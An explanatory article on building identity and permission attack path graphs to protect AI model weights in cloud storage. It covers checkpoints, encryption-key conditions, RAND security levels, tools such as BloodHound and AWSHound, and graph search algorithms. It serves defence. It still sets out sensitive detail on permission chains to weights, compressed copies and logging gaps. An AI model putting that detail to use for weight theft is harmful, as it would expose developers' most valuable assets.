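# Identity and permission attack path graphs for cloud-hosted model weights

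## Model weights, cloud identities and the idea of an attack path

An identity attack path graph is a map of who can gain whose rights inside an organisation's computer systems. Its points, or nodes, stand for accounts, groups, roles, programs and the resources they use. An arrow from A to B, called an edge, means that whoever controls A can gain the rights of B. An attack path is a chain of edges from a starting account to something worth stealing. Security teams build these graphs from their organisation's configuration to find and break such chains. At a company that develops AI, the things most worth stealing include the model weights, which are the trained numbers that make up a model.

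### Weights, checkpoints and what a thief gains

Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, over weeks or months until the model's outputs are useful. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) singles out the weights as the asset to protect because they are the product of the computing time, data and algorithmic work that make training expensive. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023.

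A thief skips that expense and needs only two things to use the stolen file: hardware to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure the numbers fit into. RAND estimated that running the model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and a thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. The developer's own service can normally filter requests, log them and close accounts, but a stolen copy runs outside that service. Training puts the habit of refusing dangerous requests into the weights themselves, but whoever holds the weights can train it away. The developer cannot recall a stolen copy. RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time as irreversibly leaked by 2024, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

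Copying the weights differs from distillation, in which an outsider collects a model's answers and trains a different model on them. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reports that US security agencies warned in September 2026 that China-based AI companies were distilling American models. Securing the stored weights does not prevent distillation, which uses only the model's answers. Research know-how is even harder to protect. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that it exists in code, documents, conversations and people's heads, whereas a developer can centralise weights on secured servers. A permission graph suits weights because they are stored in a finite number of places, and written rules control access to them.

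That number of places is larger than it sounds, because training saves many copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Red Hat's *Configuring model checkpointing for distributed training with Kubeflow Trainer V2* lists a checkpoint's contents as the weights, the optimizer state (running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each weight), the learning-rate schedule and the current training step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the total at about 840 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters. That is one weight and two running averages per parameter, at four bytes each (70 billion × 3 × 4 bytes).

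Only a third of that, 280 gigabytes, is the weights, and two bytes per weight are usually enough to run a model. A thief could therefore steal a working copy of about 140 gigabytes, a sixth of the checkpoint, and compression can shrink it further. RAND counts the size of frontier models, which reaches terabytes, as a help to defenders because large transfers are easier to notice, but it helps less than the size of the checkpoint suggests.

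### Why the weights sit in cloud storage

Most developers keep these files in object storage, a cloud service that stores files of any size in named containers (Amazon and Google call them buckets) and serves them over a network. The main examples are Amazon S3, Google Cloud Storage and Microsoft's Azure Blob Storage. Developers use it largely because a big training run occupies thousands of processors, some of which will fail, and the disks inside the machines are temporary. *Supercharging OpenAI Training with Azure Blob Storage* (Vallery and Devaraju, 2024) lists three uses for checkpoints: recovering from hardware failure, switching between jobs and evaluating the model. The machines write each checkpoint locally first and then copy it to object storage, where the finished base model is also stored. Google Cloud describes a similar arrangement, with copies in a machine's memory, in replicas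 and in Cloud Storage.

OpenAI saves the state of its training to Azure every few minutes because lost training time can cost millions of dollars a day, according to Microsoft's *OpenAI transforms AI model development with Azure Blob Storage* (2025). A ninety-day run that saved every five minutes would write almost 26,000 checkpoints, though a retention rule might delete older ones. The same source says OpenAI can now keep 1,000 petabytes of data in one storage account, where it might once have had to split them across ten. A single account is easier to run, but a carelessly granted permission over all of it exposes ten times as much data as the same permission over one of the ten smaller accounts.

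The weights also stay in the cloud after training. Microsoft's *Azure Storage innovations unlocking the future of data* (2025) describes how OpenAI trains and serves its models from Azure's object storage. Anthropic offers its Claude models to customers through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Each cloud has its own accounts and permission system, so a developer that keeps weights in more than one has to map several sets of rules.

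Developers can block public internet access to such storage. Vallery and Devaraju call private network connections critical for AI training because the data and weights are private. OpenAI also encrypts its data twice and controls access by role. Network restrictions limit where a request can come from, but whether it succeeds still depends on the identity used to make it.

### How a cloud service decides who may read a file

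Every request to a cloud service is made under an identity. An identity that can hold permissions is called a principal, and it can be a person's account, a group, a role or a program's account. The service checks the request against its policies, which are written rules that allow or deny particular actions on particular resources, such as reading the files in one bucket. If no rule allows the action, the service refuses the request. A permission boundary is a kind of policy that limits the permissions a principal can hold but grants none itself.

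People at a large developer seldom hold sensitive permissions directly. Instead, they take on a role, which is a set of permissions that other principals can use for a time. A researcher signs in under her own name, requests the role that can read checkpoints, and receives credentials that expire after some hours. One setting lists what the role may do, and a separate setting determines who may take it on. The second is an example of a trust relationship, a setting by which one system or role accepts identities that another vouches for. A trust relationship can also cover a company's whole cloud environment, which then accepts anyone the company's sign-in system has approved.

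Programs need identities as well. A training job has to save checkpoints without anyone there to enter a password, so it runs under a service identity, an account for a program or cloud service rather than a person. Anyone who can change the job's code can usually act with the job's permissions, even if no policy gives that person direct access to the weights.

When the weights are encrypted, the storage service holds the encrypted files, and a key management service holds the keys and controls who may use them. In some configurations, a reader needs permission for both the file and the key. In others, the storage service decrypts the files for anyone its own policy allows to read them. A defender therefore has to protect a target set, which includes every storage location, key and role that would give whoever controls it access to readable weights.

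Some permissions are temporary. With just-in-time elevation, an employee receives a privileged role on request for a limited period. A break-glass account, by contrast, is an emergency account that always has high privileges but goes unused until normal sign-in fails.

All of this relies on the company's record of who its people are. Active Directory is the directory for Windows networks on a company's own premises. It lists users, computers and groups, and holds many of the rights they have over one another. Entra ID is Microsoft's identity service for the cloud. Many companies copy accounts from Active Directory into Entra ID, so one employee has two linked accounts, and control of one may lead to control of the other. An attacker can therefore use an old right in the office network as a step towards a storage bucket in the cloud.

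### What a list of permissions misses

Suppose a help-desk worker, A, can reset the credentials of a researcher, B. B can take on a role, C, and C can read the weights. The organisation records these three facts in three different places.

| Permission | Where the organisation records it | Edge |
|---|---|---|
| A may reset B's credentials | Company directory | A → B |
| B may take on role C | Trust settings of the role | B → C |
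| C may read the weights | Policy on the storage | C → weights |

An auditor who checks the storage service for everyone with read access finds only the role C. A more careful auditor also checks who can take on C and finds B. Neither finds A, who can reset B's credentials, sign in as B, take on C and copy the file. Each of these permissions is sensible, because help desks reset passwords, researchers use checkpoints, and the role exists to read them.

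In a graph, this is a question of reachability. A principal has effective transitive access to the weights if at least one path, whether a single edge or a chain of edges, leads from it to a member of the target set T. In the example, only C can read the weights directly, but A, B and C all have effective transitive access. If thirty people work at the help desk and share A's right, thirty-one people can reach the weights, although the storage policy still names only one role.

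Deleting any one of the three edges breaks this chain, but a real organisation has many chains, and some deletions break far more of them than others. If most of the chains run through C, then C is a choke point, a node or edge that many attack paths share. Tightening the rules on who may take on C then breaks all those chains at once.

The first edge may not hold, however. If B signs in with a physical security key that the help desk cannot replace, a new password does not let A sign in as B. Including the edge without checking could add a false path to the graph, but omitting it could hide a real one. To avoid both errors, an analyst can label edges "certain" if they work under the policies as written and "possible" if they depend on an unresolved condition.

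SpecterOps' *State of Attack Path Management* (2025) distinguishes an access graph, which records who has access to what, from an attack graph, which records how an intruder can chain that access together. One of its cases is a 2024 flaw in VMware's ESXi, software that runs many virtual computers on one physical machine. ESXi hosts that had joined an Active Directory domain gave full control to any group named "ESX Admins", regardless of who had created it. Such a group often had only a handful of administrators as listed members, but SpecterOps found companies where misconfigured or inherited rights gave groups as broad as all signed-in users a path to it, exposing the machines to thousands of people. VMware has since fixed version 8.0 and published a workaround for 7.0. SpecterOps sells software that finds such paths and does not say how many of its clients had this one, so the case shows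 that large hidden paths occur in real companies but not how common they are.

### From login rights to cloud platforms

Researchers had used attack graphs for various threats before anyone applied them to ordinary login rights in a large company. Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) did so at Microsoft in *Heat-ray*. The nodes in their graph were machines, accounts and security groups, and an edge joined two nodes wherever one could control the other. They argued that "locally reasonable decisions" to grant privileges add up to a risk that nobody chose and that large organisations had no tools to see.

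The idea reached working security teams from the attackers' side. In April 2015, John Lambert said, "Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs." Robbins, in *How Graphs Changed The Way Hackers Attack*, recalls that he, Rohan Vazarkar and Will Schroeder released BloodHound, a free tool for mapping attack paths, about a year later. Clients paid all three to break into their networks, and they had been working out such paths by hand. The abstract of their 2016 conference talk, *Six Degrees of Domain Admin*, explains the principle with three people: Bob administers Steve's computer and Steve administers Mary's, so Bob is in effect an administrator of Mary's, perhaps without anyone having intended it.

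The first version of BloodHound covered only Active Directory, with a simple graph of three node and edge types, as its creators recall in SpecterOps' *10-Year BloodHound Anniversary Pt. 1*. By 2025 it also covered Azure, Entra ID and hybrid paths between a company's own network and the cloud. This matters for model weights because a path to them can start at an office computer and end in a storage bucket.

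### Grading defences by attacker

RAND's 2024 study grades a developer's defences on five security levels by the attackers they can probably stop: amateurs at Level 1, professional opportunists at Level 2, criminal syndicates and insiders at Level 3, most standard operations by leading state hacking groups at Level 4, and most top-priority operations by the most capable states at Level 5. At Level 2, the security team already has to track which individuals, devices, services, roles and processes have access to which resources, and remove permissions that nobody needs.

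On a narrow reading, that requirement calls for an access graph, and a developer could meet it with an accurate list that doesn't show the help-desk worker A as having access to the weights. Level 2 also leaves insiders out of its threat model, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Level 3 includes them, and RAND asks developers at that level to reduce the number of people with authorised access to the weights. A has no authorised access, so this reduction doesn't affect A's path to the weights unless it also removes one of the edges along it.

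## Listing every copy of the weights and every key that opens them

An attack path graph shows paths only to the targets someone put in it. If a defender lists the main checkpoint bucket but forgets its backup, the graph shows no path to the backup, even if many people can read it. Building the target set therefore starts with a complete inventory of copies, keys and the roles that control them.

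The defender first has to decide what counts as a copy. RAND leaves out models whose weights are not critical to secure, and sees no value in guarding particular copies of a model that its developer has published. For the remaining models, compressed and partial copies also count. RAND advises assuming that a thief needs only four bits per weight, and warns that a quarter of a model's weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. The full checkpoint of the 70-billion-parameter model takes up 840 gigabytes, but at four bits per weight the model would take up 35 gigabytes, and a quarter of its weights less than 9.

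### Where the copies are

Copies in checkpoint buckets are the easiest to list, because each training job's configuration specifies its bucket. Until the upload finishes, however, a checkpoint also exists on the training machines' own disks or on a file system they share. Access to that copy depends on the file system's rules and on who administers the machines, not on the bucket's policy. Replicas and backups have their own access policies and administrators.

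Many developers list their finished models in a model registry, a catalogue from which teams and programs fetch particular versions. Some registries hold the files, while others point to a bucket and fetch from it under their own service identity. The second kind can give the weights to a user who has no permission on the bucket, so it belongs in the target set.

Inference servers, the machines that run the model for its users, load the weights into memory and often keep a copy on disk to speed up restarts. Anyone who administers such a server can usually access the decrypted weights. Sometimes an attacker can extract data with less access than an administrator has. RAND cites LeftoverLocals, a flaw disclosed in January 2024 that let a malicious process extract data from a graphics processor's private memory, possibly including weights. RAND also lists on-premises deployment, where another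 organisation runs the model on its own premises, as an environment to protect.

Researchers' copies are the hardest to list. RAND includes "additional (less secure) copies" among its 38 ways to steal weights. Some of these copies are deliberate, such as a backup or a research team's local copy, but the security team has not secured them or does not know about them. Others are accidental, such as checkpoints left over from training or a copy a researcher meant to delete, and perhaps nobody remembers them. RAND's examples involve other kinds of data. Uber, for instance, kept backups of user databases outside its main production systems, where attackers exploited the weaker security. These examples show that the problem is real, but not how often it affects model weights.

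A single node in the graph can stand for thousands of checkpoints if they share the same access rules and the same key. Where the rules or keys differ, the defender should split the node, even within one bucket, since Google Cloud allows different encryption methods for files in the same bucket.

### Who can change the rules

A principal that cannot read the weights may be able to give itself permission. In Amazon S3, a bucket policy can grant a named user the right to download files, as AWS shows in its instructions for encrypted buckets. Anyone who can rewrite that policy can add their own account, and the same is true of a key policy, which controls who may use an encryption key. Someone who can edit a replication rule may be able to send copies of new checkpoints to a bucket they control. The roles that can make these changes belong in the target set even if they cannot read any files.

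RAND draws a wider boundary. Its restrictions on sensitive interactions cover the weights, any code that can access them, and any code or configuration that affects the system's security. That scope is sensible for deciding what to log and review, but a target set that broad would include much of the company's infrastructure, and almost every engineer would appear to have a path to a target. A more useful target set contains only the rights that give readable weights directly or after one policy change. The graph's edges can represent everything further away.

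### How encryption changes the target

Cloud services usually encrypt a file with a data key, then encrypt the data key with a second key. According to AWS, when someone reads such a file in Amazon S3, S3 sends the encrypted data key to the key management service, gets back the decrypted key and uses it to decrypt the file. The permissions a thief needs depend on whose identity the key management service checks when it decrypts the data key.

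Since January 2023, Amazon S3 has encrypted all new uploads by default with keys that it manages itself, and permission to read the file is then enough. If the developer chooses a customer-managed key, which it creates and controls in the key management service, the caller also needs permission to decrypt with that key. The same caller must have both permissions. In the earlier example, if role C can read the bucket but cannot use the key, its requests fail, and the help-desk worker A gains nothing by reaching C. Adding the rights to change policies gives a fuller condition:

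(read the file OR rewrite the bucket policy) AND (decrypt with the key OR rewrite the key policy)

S3 Bucket Keys, a cost-saving option, let the storage service temporarily keep one key for a whole bucket. AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys* explains that S3 fetches this key at least once for each requester, but later requests that use it do not trigger a check of the key policy. A principal that has just lost its decrypt permission may therefore still be able to read files for a while.

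When a file on Google Cloud is encrypted with a customer-managed key, a service identity called the service agent decrypts it, and the user reads it in the normal way. The request fails if the agent has lost permission to use the key or if someone has disabled or destroyed the key. Microsoft's *Customer-managed keys for Azure Storage encryption* describes a similar arrangement, in which Azure Storage unwraps the account's encryption key using a managed identity, a service identity that Azure maintains. Disabling the customer's key blocks all users from reading the data.

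On both of these clouds, a customer-managed key lets the developer shut off access for everyone, but it does not add a second check on each reader. If role C can read the bucket, A has a working path to the weights even if C has no permission on the key. A defender who applied Amazon's rule to all three clouds would delete real paths from the graph.

Both clouds also let a caller supply the key with each request. Microsoft requires that key for every read and write, so a thief needs both read permission and the key. The developer has to store the key somewhere, and that place belongs in the target set. Keys also end up in places where nobody intended to store them. RAND reports that Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data in 2023, including backups of employees' workstations that contained keys and passwords.

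With client-side encryption, the developer's own software encrypts the weights before uploading them, and Amazon S3 plays no part in decrypting them, according to AWS. AWS's *Amazon S3 Encryption Client concepts* explains that the client stores the encrypted data key beside the file and that a separate wrapping key decrypts the data key. A thief can download the encrypted file through one account today and gain use of the wrapping key through another account next month, even if the first account has lost its read permission by then.

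| How the developer encrypts the copy | What a thief needs |
|---|---|
| Amazon S3, default keys | Read |
| Amazon S3, customer-managed key | Read AND decrypt, through the same caller |
| Google Cloud Storage or Azure Storage, customer-managed key | Read, as long as the service's identity can use the key |
| Google Cloud Storage or Azure Storage, key supplied by the caller | Read AND possession of the key |
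| Client-side encryption | Read AND use of the wrapping key, possibly through different principals at different times |

In every row, the right to rewrite the policy that grants a permission counts as an alternative to that permission. An ordinary path search follows one chain at a time, so the defender's graph search needs special handling for the AND conditions.

The graph joins the copies with an OR because a thief needs only one of them, so it is important to record each copy's key separately. Amazon requires a customer-managed key to be in the same region as the bucket, so a replica in another region that uses such a key adds a second key to the target set. When a researcher copies a checkpoint into another bucket on Google Cloud, the copy is normally encrypted with that bucket's default key, so it stays readable if the developer later disables the original key in an emergency.

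### Finding the copies nobody listed

At Level 2, RAND asks developers either to prevent copies that break the storage rules or to search the network for them regularly. The search can start with large files. AWS inventory reports list the objects in a bucket, and on Google Cloud a user with the right permissions can list files and read most of their metadata even after someone has destroyed the encryption key. The people running the search therefore don't need to be able to read the weights, so the search need not add new paths to the graph.

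For the 70-billion-parameter model, a search for files above 800 gigabytes would find a full checkpoint stored as one file but miss the 140-gigabyte version that can run the model and the 35-gigabyte compressed one. Developers also often split a large checkpoint into many smaller files, so the search should add up sizes by folder. A low size threshold will also turn up many datasets and disk images, which someone has to sort through.

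Logs can reveal copies that a size search misses. A post on the AWS Storage Blog describes how the company Simon Data searched its logs for the files that had triggered decryption requests so it could cut its encryption costs. A defender can run the same query on the key that protects the weights and look for buckets missing from the list.

Two settings weaken this method. With Bucket Keys, AWS logs fewer of these events and records the bucket instead of the individual file. AWS also lets customers exclude key management service events from a log, but they must exclude all of them or none.

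A copy encrypted under a different key will not appear in the original key's log. The developer can still detect the copying if one principal reads an entire checkpoint and a similar amount of data soon appears elsewhere, but only if it logs individual file reads. The developer can also check where each running inference server loaded its weights from. Any source missing from the inventory is an unlisted copy. None of these methods will find a copy on a disconnected disk.

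The search may also find decoys. At Level 3, RAND suggests placing fake weights on a poorly secured server and raising an alert if anyone opens them, though it notes that many experts doubt such traps work. Most employees should not know where the decoys are, so access to a graph that labels them should be restricted.

### Keeping fewer copies

Fewer copies make the inventory easier to complete. RAND calls centralising copies a prerequisite for many other forms of security and control. At Level 2, weights may be stored only on servers, not on laptops. At Level 3, they are kept in a small number of centrally managed locations, at most 20 people can copy them, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy.

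Level 3 also bars even authorised users from reading the weights directly. They must use restricted interfaces, one of which lets researchers run any code on the weights but limits how much data can leave. RAND's example limit is one gigabyte a month per researcher, with at most 50 accounts. At that rate, all 50 accounts together would need 20 months to extract a one-terabyte model, or five months if they first compressed it to a quarter of its size. Under such a tight limit, a defender can reasonably leave a single researcher out of the target set, but must include anyone who can raise the limit. RAND concedes that many current workflows, including popular tools for debugging and interpretability research (the study of how a model works internally), require full access to the weights and would break these rules.

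*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for RAND's highest security level, goes further and proposes keeping the most sensitive models in Weight Enclaves, isolated sections of a network that has no connection to the outside world. Training, inference and any other work that needs direct access to the weights take place inside an enclave. Each enclave occupies a single facility and runs only tested, cryptographically signed code. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, so that even an undetected thief could not extract the weights in a useful time. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media.

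This design would remove several kinds of target. The draft bans interactive coding inside an enclave, which gives researchers little chance to make casual copies. It also calls for AI chips that decrypt the weights internally, using keys that the host machine cannot read. Administrators of inference servers would then no longer be targets, although Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current commercial chips do not meet this requirement. The design would also add a few targets, including the physical media and whoever can approve and sign code for the enclave.

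The rule that enclaves may not connect directly to one another over a network burdens developers that train a model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether such training could work at all under this rule. The design also suits ordinary cloud hosting poorly. RAND suspected that a cloud provider's standard service could not provide even the less demanding isolation RAND recommends at Level 4, though a more specialised service might.

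## Turning permissions into edges and searching for paths

With the targets listed, a defender can build the rest of the graph. A program exports the organisation's configuration, applies rules that turn permissions into edges, and searches those edges for paths to the weights.

### Collecting the configuration

The export needs only read access. It collects users, groups and computers from Active Directory and Entra ID, along with each group's members and the rights that accounts hold over one another. It also collects sign-in sessions, because whoever controls a computer may be able to steal the credentials it holds for signed-in users. Sessions start and end throughout the day, so a single export misses many of them.

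On AWS, one request returns every user, group and role in an account, along with their policies and trust settings. SpecterOps' *AWSHound* (2026) describes a free collector that can make this request in all of a company's AWS accounts and then read the settings of storage, keys, servers and other services. The collector never requests passwords, access keys or stored secrets. If it cannot get into an account, it logs the failure and continues. In the finished graph, that account looks the same as one with no paths.

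A lab that wants to protect weights has to change some of the collector's defaults. The storage part is off unless the user asks for it, because it usually takes the most resources to run. For access to every account, the instructions give the example of a role that AWS creates in new accounts, which normally has full administrator rights. Anyone who controlled a collector with that role could read the weights, so the lab should create a read-only role instead. The collector also draws edges to a key only from principals in the same account, so if a lab keeps its keys in a separate account, the graph will be missing the edges to them from principals in other accounts.

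### Rules that turn permissions into edges

Each rule looks for a particular kind of fact in the export and draws an edge wherever it finds one.

| Rule | Fact that creates an edge from A to B |
|---|---|
| Membership | A belongs to group B or can add itself to it |
| Taking on a role | A may take on role B, and B's trust settings accept A |
| Resetting credentials | A can reset B's password or create a new access key for B |
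| Editing a policy | A can rewrite the trust settings of role B so that they accept A |
| Running code | A can change the code of a program that runs as B |

BloodHound's graph also contains relationships that do not give an attacker control of the node at their end. SpecterOps' *Traversable Edges* explains that the path search follows only the others, called traversable edges. Only 36 of AWSHound's 156 kinds of edge are traversable.

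To assume a role on AWS, a principal needs permission, and the role's trust policy must accept that principal. AWSHound records the acceptance as a non-traversable edge and adds a traversable one only if both conditions hold. Trust policies often name a whole account instead of an individual principal. SpecterOps' *Attack Path Management Comes to AWS* (2026) points out that this can let in principals created after the policy was written, so a role can gain new incoming edges without anyone editing it.

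Overly broad rules fill the graph with false paths. BloodHound used to have one edge type for trust between Active Directory domains, the units a company divides its directory into. In *BloodHound v8*, Kohler (2025) explains that SpecterOps replaced it with four types because the old edge made harmless trusts look like attack routes.

Rules that are too narrow miss real paths. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TAC*, reviewed more than 14,000 AWS operations to find out how many rules AWS needs. They grouped the operations that pass permissions from one entity to another into 219 templates. Each template specifies the type of entity that gains permissions, the type it gains them from, and the operations that cause this. For example, one template covers a user who gains a group's permissions when added to the group.

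| Category | How a principal gains permissions | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Permission delegation | Gets another service to make the change, for example by updating a deployment that sets a program's role | 149 |
| Code execution | Runs code under another identity | 42 |
| Permission request | Asks the access system directly, for example to attach a policy to itself | 15 |
| Credential takeover | Creates or resets another identity's credentials | 7 |
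| Permission inheritance | Joins a group or otherwise comes to inherit permissions | 6 |

Delegation accounts for two thirds of the templates. It is easy to overlook because a principal that has no right to edit a policy may still be able to update a deployment that changes one.

### Applying the rules until nothing new appears

Gaining one right can make another edge possible, so a single pass through the rules is not enough. The program works in a loop:

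1. Give each principal the rights that its own policies grant.
2. For every edge A → B, add B's rights to A's.
3. Wherever A's new rights satisfy a rule, draw the new edge.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a full pass adds nothing.

If R(A) is the set of rights that A holds, and A has edges to B₁, B₂ and so on up to Bₖ, step 2 replaces R(A) with

R(A) ∪ R(B₁) ∪ R(B₂) ∪ … ∪ R(Bₖ)

A fixed point is a state in which another pass changes nothing. The loop always reaches one because it only adds rights and edges, and a finite set of principals can have only finitely many of each.

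Hu and colleagues illustrate the method with a simplified version of the 2019 breach at the bank Capital One, which exposed more than 100 million customer records. The attacker controlled a server that ran under one role. In the first pass, the server gains that role's rights, which include permission to take on a second role, so the method adds an edge from the server to the second role. In the second pass, the server gains the second role's right to read the stored data, which no policy gave it directly.

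### Searching backwards from the weights

Once the edges are in place, searching backwards from the targets is much faster than searching forwards from each principal in turn. A reverse breadth-first search starts by putting the members of the target set in a queue. It takes the first node from the queue, finds every traversable edge that ends there, and adds the nodes at the other end to the back of the queue unless it has already reached them. When the queue is empty, every principal the search has reached has effective transitive access. The search reaches nodes in order of their distance from the targets, so it also gives the length of each principal's shortest path.

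The search adds each node to the queue at most once and examines each edge at most once, so its running time is proportional to V + E, written O(V+E), for a graph with V nodes and E edges. SpecterOps ran AWSHound on an organisation with more than 500 AWS accounts and got about 160,000 nodes and 10.5 million edges. One backward search handles at most about 10.7 million nodes and edges. Separate forward searches from every node could take up to 160,000 times as long. Working out which edges exist takes longer than searching them, and accounted for most of the run's 15 minutes of processing.

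A fictional AI lab has two roles, Train and Release, that can each read and decrypt the weights. Training jobs run under Train, and six administrators can assume Release to prepare a finished model for customers. Every policy change requires a review that no one can pass alone.

The search starts at the weights and finds Train and Release. It then finds the six administrators, who each have an edge to Release, and stops. Train adds nobody else with access, because the graph does not yet include the systems that start training jobs or the people who control them.

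### Rights that work only in combination

An ordinary edge has one starting point, so it cannot represent a requirement for two things at once. Suppose the defender added a node for "change the bucket policy" and drew an edge to it from each person who can take part in the review. The search would report that each of them could open the bucket alone, which the review prevents.

A hypergraph can represent the requirement correctly because its edges, called hyperedges, can join more than two nodes. A hyperedge from {X, Y} to Z can mean that an attacker needs both X and Y to gain Z. Most tools avoid hypergraphs by checking for such combinations in a separate step before the search. In Active Directory, for example, two replication rights are harmless separately but together let their holder copy the directory's password data. BloodHound looks for principals with both rights and gives each a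 single traversable edge. Similarly, if a principal can create a role, attach an administrator's policy to it and assume it, AWSHound draws one edge from that principal to the whole account.

In the fictional lab, a role gets an edge to the weights if it can both read the files and decrypt them. Train and Release can do both, so each gets an edge. AWSHound has separate edges for reading a bucket and for decrypting with a key. Its key edges are not traversable, because decrypting yields data and not a new identity. A defender who uses AWSHound should find the principals that have both rights and search for paths to them.

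This check is too strict where an attacker can use different principals for different parts of the theft, as with client-side encryption. The defender can then run two backward searches, one from the principals that can read the file and one from those that can use the wrapping key, and keep every principal that appears in both. Amazon's customer-managed keys also require both searches if one of the rights is a right to rewrite a policy, because an attacker who controls one account that can rewrite the bucket policy and another that can decrypt can use the first to give the second read access.

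More complicated combinations need a forward search on the hypergraph. The search starts from one principal, counts each hyperedge's unmet requirements, and opens the hyperedge when its count reaches zero. One search takes time proportional to the total size of the hyperedges, but the defender has to repeat it for every starting principal. An ordinary backward search that treats each AND as an OR can reduce the number of repeats. It finds every principal that has a path, plus some that don't, and the forward search then has to check only these principals.

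Even this method starts from one attacker with one account, so it misses cases where an attacker who has taken over two reviewers' accounts could pass the lab's review. The search has to start from pairs of people to find these cases. The six administrators make 15 pairs, but a company of 1,000 people has 499,500.

A model can use a hypergraph without handling AND conditions, where an attacker must first gain several things. In *Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms*, Sitharaman, Karim and colleagues (2025) use hyperedges to group users, roles and resources that belong together, not to represent these conditions. They answer questions about access by finding where the groups overlap. They calculate that their method should be about 100,000 times faster than a common alternative for 1,000 users, but they support this only with proof sketches, and their experiments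 showed a tenfold improvement.

### Why the general question has no algorithm

The fixed-point loop stops because the set of principals does not grow. In real systems, people create accounts, roles and files all the time, which makes the question much harder.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, modelled a computer system as a table. Each row is a subject, such as a user or a running program, each column is an object, such as a file, and each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. A command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, can add or delete rights and create or destroy subjects and objects. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given table, can put a particular right into a cell that did not have it.

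Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system. Their proof builds a Turing machine, a simple model of a general-purpose computer, out of permissions. Each subject represents one cell of the machine's tape and owns the subject that represents the next cell. Other rights record the symbol in each cell and the machine's current state. The commands imitate the machine's steps and create a new subject whenever the machine needs more tape. A certain right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can predict for every machine whether that will happen.

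The theorem still allows a proof that one particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues concluded that researchers would have to work on restricted cases. Banning the creation of new subjects and objects makes the safety question answerable, but answering it probably still takes exponential time in the worst case. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li (2006) found and repaired two errors in the 1976 paper, one in a proof about systems with very simple commands and the other in an argument linking two versions of the safety question. They also showed that several more natural versions of the question are also undecidable.

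The take-grant model gets a fast answer by fixing the commands in advance. Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, introduced the algorithm. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, sets out the model's four rules:

- **Take:** if X has the "take" right over Y, X can copy any right that Y has.
- **Grant:** if X has the "grant" right over Y, X can give Y any right that X has.
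- **Create:** X can create a new node and give itself rights over it.
- **Remove:** X can give up its own rights over a node.

If every node is a subject that can act, P can obtain a right over Q when some subject already has that right and a chain of take and grant edges connects P to that subject. The edges can point in either direction, so the algorithm only has to check whether two nodes are connected, which takes time proportional to V + E. The algorithm still works when new nodes can be created, even though node creation made the general question undecidable.

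Direction does not matter in the model because it assumes that everyone cooperates. Two colleagues who want to share a right can create a new node and pass the right through it, whichever way the original edge pointed. A thief cannot count on such help, so an attack path graph has to keep the direction of its edges. For example, a help-desk worker who can reset a researcher's credentials can take over the researcher's account, but the researcher cannot take over the help desk.

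Snyder also studied transfers with less cooperation. His test for theft excludes transfers in which an existing holder gives the right away, and his measure of "conspiracy" is the smallest number of subjects that must act for a right to reach a given node. In those terms, the fictional lab's review is meant to ensure that a policy change requires a conspiracy of at least two people.

Practical attack path graphs stay tractable by giving up some generality. They keep the set of nodes fixed during the search and represent the most dangerous kinds of creation with predefined edges, such as AWSHound's edge for creating an administrator role. They also assume that an attacker never loses a right after gaining it. Tripunitara and Li call such systems monotonic and note that researchers have often approximated real systems this way to make safety decidable. Deny rules do not fit this assumption,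 so a graph builder has to handle them before the search begins.

Asking whether a path exists, instead of which attack has the minimum cost, also makes the search easier. *CloudLens* (Kazdagli, Tiwari and Kumar, 2024) proved that finding the minimum-cost attack is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. For example, if the weights are split into many parts and several roles can each read some of them, a thief who wants the whole model with the fewest roles has to solve set cover, a standard NP-hard problem. Checking whether the thief can get all the parts is easy, because the thief can take on every available role. The proof lets one identity use several roles in one attack. The paper's general description of the model forbids this, but a real attacker can hold credentials for several roles at once.

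### What existing tools model

The main free tools differ in which systems they cover and in how carefully they check each edge.

| Tool | What it covers | How it decides whether to draw an edge |
|---|---|---|
| BloodHound | Active Directory, Entra ID and Azure, with extensions for other systems | Applies a rule for each type of relationship |
| AWSHound | AWS principals, storage, keys and several computing services | Evaluates the policies that apply to each action |
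| PMapper | AWS users and roles | Simulates AWS's authorisation decisions |
| Cartography | Assets on more than 30 platforms | Records relationships without checking whether the permissions work |

The descriptions of PMapper and Cartography come from SpecterOps, which makes BloodHound and says it has not checked how thorough PMapper's simulation is. Cartography is suited to taking inventory of resources and their connections, and the security tool Prowler runs attack path queries on Cartography's graph. Security Risk Advisors' *Pruning Garden Paths in AWS with Neph* found that earlier AWS tools covered few resource types and that users could add more only by modifying the core code. When the target is a lab's storage bucket, a tool that maps only users and roles omits the last edge of every path.

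SpecterOps released OpenGraph in July 2025 to extend BloodHound's coverage. OpenGraph accepts nodes and edges from any system that a user can model as a graph, and SpecterOps has used it to map password vaults and GitHub code repositories. AWSHound is also built on it. Techzine (2026) reported that in early 2026 SpecterOps added support for GitHub, the sign-in service Okta and centrally managed Macs to its paid product. An AI lab could use OpenGraph to add its own job scheduler or model registry, which no vendor is likely to cover, but the lab would have to write the edge rules itself.

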